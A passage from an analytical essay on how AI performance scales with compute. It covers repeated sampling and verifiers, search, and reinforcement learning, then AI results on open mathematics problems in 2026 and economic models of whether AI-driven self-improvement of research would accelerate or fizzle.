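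On a single problem the curve is steep, and about seven times as many tries raise the chance of success from 20 percent to 80 percent. The curve for a benchmark is much flatter because its problems vary widely in difficulty. The last column below is for a set in which p is 0.1 for a fifth of the problems, 0.01 for another fifth, and so on down to 0.00001.

| Tries | One problem with p = 0.001 | Average over the mixed set |
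|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tries, k, solves roughly another fifth of the problems in the set. The average success rate therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of k, although the success rate on any single problem does not.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when such averages follow a power law. After k tries, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success chance per try below about 1/k, so their number depends on how many very hard problems the set contains. If the share of problems with success chance below x shrinks like xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unsolved share falls like k^(−b). For example, if success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly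 1/(k + 1). If b is 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve the unsolved share. They confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that improvement is exponential on each problem and follows a power law on average.

Brown and colleagues had measured these curves with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. But the Pythia models, which probably saw little code in training, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

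METR (2026) cites an older system, DeepMind's AlphaCode, which solved almost none of its programming problems on the first try, over 15 percent with 1,000 tries and over 30 percent with a million.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. That is fair for formal proofs and mostly fair for code with good tests, but elsewhere someone or something has to pick out the right attempt. Brown and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B made 10,000 attempts at each competition mathematics problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. When the answer was chosen by majority vote or by a reward model, a network trained to score answers, the extra attempts raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points, from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

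Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why voting among more attempts stops improving accuracy. With enough votes, the winner is the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, a particular wrong one 40 percent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts is then almost certainly wrong, which is worse than a single attempt. They estimate that the vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts, and accuracy can't rise above the share of problems on which the most common answer is right.

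An imperfect checker also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a small probability p of being right, an accepted answer is right with probability of about p/(p + f). With p at one in a million and f at one in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Benefiting from a thousand times more attempts on harder problems therefore requires a checker that makes about a thousand times fewer mistakes. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, cite experiments in which choosing the answer with the highest learned score gave better results at first, then worse ones, as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more answers that the scorer overrates.

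### Guided search

A search program can also score partial solutions and use its compute on the promising ones. Hariri and colleagues describe several versions. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial solutions and keeps the best after each step. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses for board games, divides its compute between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely explored. The scores come from a network trained to evaluate reasoning steps, or from completing a partial solution several times and counting successes.

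Scoring each step of a proof can greatly reduce the search. If a proof has 10 steps and there are 10 candidates for each, blind search may have to try 10¹⁰ complete proofs. With a perfect scorer, a program only needs to score 100 steps.

Real scorers make mistakes, and if a program discards the right partial solution, no amount of later compute can recover it. If the scorer ranks the right step first 90 percent of the time and the program keeps only the top candidate, the right path survives all 10 steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the program keeps three candidates and the right one is among them 99 percent of the time, that probability rises to 90 percent. Tripling the compute adds 55 percentage points, but widening the search further can add at most 10 more.

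The gain per tenfold increase in compute therefore depends mostly on the scorer, and a figure for one system doesn't apply to another. Comparisons with repeated attempts also have to include the compute spent on scoring. The cleanest measured curve is still the S-shaped curve Jones found for Hex.

### More reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. Ord reads OpenAI's graphs for o1 as showing that 100 times more compute for this stage raised AIME accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, half the slope for inference compute. The training curve for its successor, o3, is similar, rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord concludes that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference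 takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning mainly shifts the inference curve instead of making it steeper. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. Reinforcement learning also extends the curve to longer answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better than the model it was probably based on when both wrote equally long answers, but it could make good use of answers about 30 times longer.

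These gains were cheap at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. When reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase in it raises the total cost by only 9 percent. Once it costs as much as the rest, another tenfold increase makes training cost 5.5 times as much. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and could afford perhaps one or two more tenfold increases.

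Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, since it comes from slopes that Ord read off a few points on published charts. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one comparison at smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used one. METR's time horizons have grown faster in 2026 than before, which gives Ord's pessimism little support but doesn't show how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning.

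### Better or worse than brute force

Making independent attempts and testing them with a reliable checker is a form of brute-force search, because no attempt uses information from the others. It serves as a baseline for judging the other methods.

| Method and test | Range of compute | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, o1 on AIME (Ord) | 100-fold | 30 |
| More reinforcement learning, o1 on AIME (Ord) | 100-fold | 17 |
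| Attempts with a checker, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite (Brown and colleagues) | 1 to 250 attempts | 17 |
| Attempts with a checker, AlphaCode on contest problems (METR) | 1,000 to 1 million attempts | 5 |
| Voting or reward model, Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics (Brown and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 attempts | 0.5 |

Longer reasoning has a steeper slope than brute force, and attempts without a checker have a much flatter one. The models and tests differ, so only large gaps in the table are meaningful. But brute force kept improving results over four to six tenfold increases in compute, while longer reasoning often levels off sooner. o1's odds of success rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a fourfold gain per tenfold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues' chess programs gained at the same rate, though this is probably a coincidence.

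Repeated attempts by a trained model have a far better starting point than Levin's universal search, which starts with no knowledge. But extra compute extends both searches at the same rate, so a thousand times more attempts still reaches only solutions that are up to a thousand times less likely.

Longer reasoning can use extra compute more efficiently than repeated guessing when the model knows a method for solving the problem. Guessing the 40-digit product of two 20-digit numbers takes around 10⁴⁰ tries, while schoolbook multiplication takes 400 single-digit products and some additions, which fit in a few thousand tokens. If the model knows no such method, it may only use the longer chain of reasoning to try one idea after another.

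### What the gains cost

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If a better score requires 30 times more tokens, every answer of that quality costs about 30 times as much, and having more customers doesn't reduce the cost per answer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found that on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour the task would take a human when tasks were 45 minutes long, and about $120 per hour when they were two hours long. One attempt therefore costs about $10 on the shorter tasks and $240 on the longer ones, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times longer. If this pattern held more widely, spending a thousand times more would let a model handle tasks about eight times longer. But two data points are too few to establish this, and once a model reaches its plateau, it gains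 almost nothing from more spending.

Critics of Ord's analysis compared successive models instead of different budgets for one model. They found that the cost of running each new model at its time horizon hadn't risen relative to the cost of a person. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Ord's results and theirs can both be true, because pushing one model to its limit is expensive, but the next model can often do the same task comfortably within its own limit.

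A weaker model with more attempts can also be cheaper. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. Replacing training compute with inference compute is generally less attractive. By MIRI's estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original, and this substitution works worst on long, difficult tasks.

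Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen quickly. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, at about a third of the cost. It roughly estimates that prices fall overall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, and Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of 13. At Epoch AI's rate, a result that costs 100 times the usual budget today would fit the usual budget in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, since very small models may never make good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models trained to imitate larger ones.

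## AI's record on open problems and professional work

Most of the tests in the last two sections have known answers. A model can't have seen the solution to an open problem in training, and a computer can check a formal proof however the model found it. In 2026, AI companies spent between a few hundred dollars and several million on single open problems in mathematics, so their results are some evidence of what compute can achieve on such problems.

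### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, which produced results on just over 9 percent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 percent of the problems posed. Complete Lean proofs cover 42 percent of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs.

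The results come from most areas of mathematics. Besides the Unique Games theorem, they include the proof that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in little more than n^2.25 steps. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered that exponent only from about 2.376 to 2.371. Another manuscript, 62 pages long, proves that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was true for whole-number solutions. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity the next day that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

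Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues convert OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking into very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 per result. This average excludes failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

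The release is better evidence than a list of successes because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. In an earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. That average of $200 per solution doesn't show whether the model solves nearly every problem or only one in a hundred.

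Success rates depend on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate of 9 percent with the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also report that the October successes include 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI posed at most 500 of these, so its success rate on them was at least 18 percent, about twice the overall rate. A problem's importance therefore seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

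Counting solved problems can also mislead because some matter far more than others. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wants to weight problems by importance. The paper contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, which motivated whole subfields, with ten obscure problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

A month before the October release, OpenAI had spent far more on one problem. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, so that an initially smooth flow breaks down. The question had been open for about 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time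 in total. Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) cites news reports that the effort cost around $15 million, which is 15,000 to 150,000 times the average cost of an October result.

Navier–Stokes isn't necessarily 15,000 times harder than the average October problem. Without a comparable run by 100 or 1,000 agents, there is no way to tell whether a much smaller effort would have been enough.

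The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than √x. The October release included a 199-page proof that the error is at most roughly x^(7/8), which is a large step towards the hypothesis. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error there to around 3 × 10¹⁷, while the hypothesis would limit it to around 10¹⁰. OpenAI did not obtain this result by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of compute.

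On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

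Alpöge's result, the most famous of the year, is almost useless for estimating returns to compute. He hasn't disclosed how much compute he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. He also guided Claude with his own expertise, and nobody knows what Claude would have done with the same compute and no guidance.

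The result is more useful as evidence against the reasonable suspicion that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, replies in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that people had named this problem for decades beforehand as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. This answers the objection that admirers chose the problem after the fact. But one success is not enough to estimate a success rate, and P versus NP, which is nearly as famous, remains open.

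### Checking proofs that people had already found

AI agents also translated two famous human proofs into Lean. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups (the mathematical descriptions of symmetry). Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, so the agents translated more than 600 pages a day on average. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

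A published proof makes the search much easier because it supplies the intermediate statements. If a proof has 1,000 of these, and an agent needs 100 attempts to prove each one from those before it, then an agent that is given the statements and can check each separately needs 100,000 attempts in all. The compute needed grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Someone looking for a new proof must also find the right intermediate statements, and a wrong choice can waste all the work that follows. The two projects therefore show that AI can carry out very long arguments, but they are weak evidence about how much compute it takes to discover one.

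### What a larger budget bought

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The best score on it was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The odds of success rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, a factor of roughly 770 in 14 months. Effective compute grew about 15-fold in that time if it grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI had revised the problems and the models may have used more compute per answer.

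Weeks earlier, a pre-release version of the same model had scored 3 percent on a test of open problems described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant and difficult problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left behind. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

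Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All others | 0 of 172 | None |

The first run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or 3 percent. All attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved five, or 7 percent. That is a gain of about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase, close to the 5 points that AlphaCode gained on programming problems, but the similarity means little with so few solutions.

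GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems and in none of 172 on the others. If every attempt on the others had the same chance of success, that chance would very probably be below 2 percent, so repeating the attempts a few more times would be unlikely to solve many more problems. A slightly larger budget for each attempt seemed to help, since every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the original $300 limit.

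Epoch AI changed the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one. It proposes a systematic test as future work. Requiring proofs in Lean also hides some of the models' ability to find solutions. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof filled 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked one deep result.

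### Proof search and the benefits of P = NP

Finding a proof of a given length is NP-complete, but the results of 2026 show that a statement mathematicians care about can be far from the worst case. At 3,000 symbols per page from an alphabet of 50, there are about 10^316,000 possible strings as long as the 62-page proof about equations, far too many to search exhaustively with any of the budgets above.

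A trained model starts much closer to the answer. A run of 20 million tokens has room for only 1,000 complete drafts of a 20,000-token proof. If the drafts were independent, about one in a thousand would have to be right for the run to succeed. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the model would then have been about 10 bits short of the solution.

This calculation applies only to proofs the model found. We can't tell from the 3,600 or so failures in OpenAI's release whether those problems have short solutions that the model missed.

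In his November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that can't already be done by other means. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth $7 million, because it could be used to find proofs for the other six. In 2022 Fortnow argued that machine learning was leading to "Optiland", a world with the benefits of P = NP in which cryptography still works. He dreamed of giving an AI system one of his papers and having it fill in the details and verify the proof, but thought that was a long way off. Less than five years later, AI models find the proofs themselves.

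Codes are an exception because learned methods rely on structure that a new problem shares with old ones, and people who design codes try to avoid such structure. A fast algorithm for SAT would work on codes too, and it would also show when a problem has no solution. Gödel's machine could establish that a statement has no proof of up to n symbols, whereas a language model's failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

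Such an algorithm could also find the shortest proof by testing one length after another. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to turn the Riemann proof into prose came to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A far shorter proof may well exist, but nobody has a practical way to search for the shortest one.

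Fortnow believes that P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with by itself, although he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. Gasarch accepts that AI is combining known ideas, and he wonders whether within ten years it might complete all the mathematics that known techniques allow. If it does, the returns to compute could fall abruptly.

The October result on prime numbers partly fits Gasarch's description. According to its manuscript, the main contribution is making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. But Gasarch doubts that AI will find every connection between known ideas within ten years, or perhaps ever. Many failed AI attempts at a problem would therefore not prove that the problem needs a new idea.

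### Work without a proof checker

The record is much weaker on work that people have to judge. In Hong's November test, no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from the organisation's work. Hand-graded scores against that standard averaged 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

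An average score of 82 percent can still mean no passes, so the headline result depends on where Epoch AI set the pass mark. The tasks also come from a single organisation. How the models failed is more informative than the headline result. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

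That preference limits what extra compute can achieve. A model that favours its usual kind of work will probably discard an unusually good draft, however many drafts it writes. The models' reliance on first attempts may be easier to correct, because it suggests that they left some useful compute unused.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence for the gap, including Epoch AI's test and METR's task of designing new AI evaluations, in which no model produced a useful design. There is less evidence that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's test measured performance at only one point in time, and performance on open-ended work may also be improving, but more slowly.

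The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. Human referees used to check new proofs, and Lean now automates much of that work. But Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so a model gets no credit for explaining it well. Gasarch writes that even experts found most of the October papers hard to read. Fortnow asked Claude for a better account of the Unique Games proof and got one, so some of the poor writing may reflect OpenAI's instructions to its model rather than a limit on models' ability.

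## Models of self-improvement when each step is harder than the last

AI research differs from most other work because its results can speed up further AI research. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Researchers use several simple models to work out whether progress then speeds up, stays steady or fades.

### Naam's argument

In 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that self-improvement would fade, in two blog posts that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. His example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and crudest methods take about n² steps for a problem of size n. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N also takes N² units of effort, and that the team that builds the first AI has a combined intelligence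 of 1 and can supply one unit. An AI twice as capable as the team can supply two units, enough to design a successor with an intelligence of √2, or 1.41, about 70 percent of its own.

If the successor does the same, the next designs reach 1.19 and 1.09, and the series sinks back towards the level of the human team. But by the same rule, the team needed 4 units of effort to design an AI of intelligence 2, and Naam's calculation assumes that this AI has only a quarter of the time the team had. With equal time, it supplies 8 units of effort and designs a successor of intelligence √8 = 2.83, which is 41 percent better than itself. The next designs reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4.

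Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay, objects that an AI could always get 100 percent of its own intelligence by copying itself. Copying prevents the decline but brings no progress. Branwen's second, more important objection concerns Naam's follow-up post. For that post, a reader named Paul Baumbart used a spreadsheet to test several ways difficulty might rise with intelligence, and Naam concluded that almost any non-linear rise prevents a runaway. Branwen takes this to mean that every step gets the same amount of computation, such as one year on one chip, which buys a smaller gain each time. But rising difficulty could equally mean that each doubling of intelligence takes more chip-years than the last, in which case growth stops only if the AI can't get more chips.

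Branwen adds that growth would matter even if it eventually stopped, because an AI that levels off well above the human level would still have abilities that people lack.

### A model in which work accumulates

Naam's calculation also makes each AI start from nothing, whereas real researchers build on earlier results. To correct this, let E be all the research effort spent so far, and suppose that reaching level I takes a total of E = I^p. Suppose also that AI does all the research and supplies effort at a rate equal to its level, so dE/dt = I. Differentiating E = I^p gives dE/dt = p·I^(p−1)·dI/dt. Setting the two rates equal gives

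dI/dt = I^(2−p) / p

If I starts at 1 and p isn't 1, the solution is

I^(p−1) = 1 + (p − 1)·t / p

The table shows how long it takes to reach higher levels. One unit of time is how long a researcher at level 1 would take to redo all the work that led to level 1.

| Total effort to reach level I | Growth of I over time | Time to level 2 | Time to level 10 | Time to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
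| I^0.5 | 1/(1 − t)², infinite at t = 1 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| I | Exponential, eᵗ | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| I² | Linear, 1 + t/2 | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| I³ | Square root, √(1 + 2t/3) | 4.5 | 149 | 15,000 |
| 2^(I−1) | Roughly logarithmic | 0.67 | 62 | 6 × 10²⁷ |

For any p below 1, the level becomes infinite at time p/(1 − p). With an exponential cost, each level takes almost twice as long as the last, so the level rises by about one whenever the elapsed time doubles. Naam's N² cost gives linear growth, so he was right that the level doesn't run away, but in this model it keeps rising.

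In all these cases except the last, each doubling of I takes 2^p times as much effort as the one before. The AI also works twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes 2^(p−1) times as long. Progress can therefore speed up even though each doubling is harder. With p = 0.5, a doubling takes 1.41 times the effort but only 0.71 times as long.

In this model, *I* means the rate at which an AI does useful research, so there is no need to choose a unit for intelligence. The model can't be used to predict what an AI at level 100 could do outside research.

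### The returns parameter

Researchers usually describe these curves with a returns parameter r, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If E = I^p, doubling E multiplies I by 2^(1/p), which is 1/p doublings, so r = 1/p. This means r is above 1 when p is below 1. Naam's N² has p = 2, so r = 0.5.

The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Tom Davidson's names for the two sides of the threshold. In a "software singularity", r is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last, even on a fixed stock of chips. In a "software fizzle", r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Returns must worsen at some point before progress becomes infinite, so the infinite value in the formula is not a prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, also includes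 the case where AI only multiplies the speed of progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for this kind of calculation a year before Naam's posts, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He focused on the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a mind's abilities improve when its own thinking goes into building larger, faster or better-designed minds. He wanted each side of the debate to write down its curve, so that people could see which curves were inconsistent with the historical record. One of his examples was human evolution, in which brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years. He saw no sign that successive gains took natural selection vastly longer, which counts against the curves where difficulty rises most steeply. But larger brains didn't make natural selection more efficient, so this is evidence about how hard improvement is when earlier gains don't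 speed up later ones. It is also weak evidence about human or AI researchers, who search for better designs in a very different way.

### Estimates of r

If research effort and its results both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the results divided by that of the effort. The two estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier, threefold and sixfold a year, amount to 1.58 and 2.58 doublings a year. r would be 1.58 or 2.58 if the effort behind this progress doubled every year, and 0.79 or 1.29 if it quadrupled. A modest error in either rate can therefore move r across the threshold.

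Better records exist for some narrower fields. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep public records of their tests, and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, imply an r of about 0.3 for productivity in the US economy and about 5 for the density of computer chips.

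| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, if its products did the research |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.3 | About 5 times as long |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | About 1.2 times as long |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 times as long |
| Density of computer chips | 5 | 0.6 times as long |

The estimates for the two kinds of software lie on either side of 1, and neither field is the same as research on general AI systems. In a 2025 model for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. If r is spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58 percent chance of being above 1. They concluded that full automation of AI research had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These probabilities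 mostly reflect their judgment about which values of r are plausible, because the data rule out very few.

If r is slightly above 1, progress accelerates mildly. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, so after a thousandfold improvement progress is only about three times faster than at the start. With r at 0.8, progress is nearly six times slower after the same improvement.

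### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate over a long period. He considers the prediction of such growth a strong claim, and thinks its defenders haven't supplied the strong evidence it needs. He expects growth to slow down partly because good ideas get harder to find, any step that doesn't speed up becomes a bottleneck, and computing hardware has physical limits.

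For the first reason, he relies on Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density growing at the same pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. This shows that ideas got harder to find, but it doesn't put r below 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled only 4.2 times, a ratio of about 5. If better chips had done all the research and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated sharply.

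The need for new factories and machines with each new generation of chips would still have held them back. This supports Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks, which is harder to answer. Software can spread to existing computers within hours, but developers still have to test new methods, which takes compute.

Thorstad also points to fields where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This argument depends on the units used to measure performance, as with the chess ratings earlier. A linear rise in an AI's benchmark score could correspond to a linear or an exponential rise in its research speed, and only an exponential rise would keep the feedback going.

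### Whether experiments need ever more compute

So far the model has left out the compute that research needs for experiments. Suppose instead that research effort is a Cobb–Douglas function, L^α·C^(1−α), where L is the amount of research labour, C is the compute for experiments and α is between 0 and 1. If C is fixed and AI supplies labour L = I, effort grows only in proportion to I^α, and progress accelerates only if α·r is above 1. If labour and compute are equally important, α is 0.5 and r has to be above 2. The estimates of r for Stockfish and computer vision are both below 2.

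With this function, enough extra labour can still make research as fast as you like. Some economists expect labour and compute to complement each other more strictly. They use the formula

effort = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour there is. With compute fixed at 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is about 6 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. Nobody has measured ρ well, yet a small change in it determines whether unlimited AI labour could speed up research 6 times or 32 times.

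In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using a decade of data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour replaced compute easily, so limited compute put no ceiling on progress. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, labour hardly replaced compute at all.

Suppose a company has enough compute for 20 training runs as large as its latest model's. If researchers can test a new idea only at full size, the company can test 20 ideas, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million AI copies of them. If tests at a thousandth of that size are enough, it can test 20,000. Scaling laws suggest that small tests are often informative, but a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one.

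Good researchers can also get more from the same compute by choosing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and finding bugs before a run starts. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. These savings raise the ceiling but may not remove it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also considers the possibility that many new algorithms work only at larger scales, so a company with a fixed amount of compute might never discover them.

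Training time also limits self-improvement, because most improvements don't affect an AI that does research until a new model is trained with them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, added this delay to its computer model in August. The change made very fast growth less likely in the model's forecasts.

### The speed-up measured at Anthropic

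Until 2026, nobody could test these models against research that AI had noticeably sped up. METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated, as mentioned earlier, that the company's AI models now improve about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

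Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped in late 2025.

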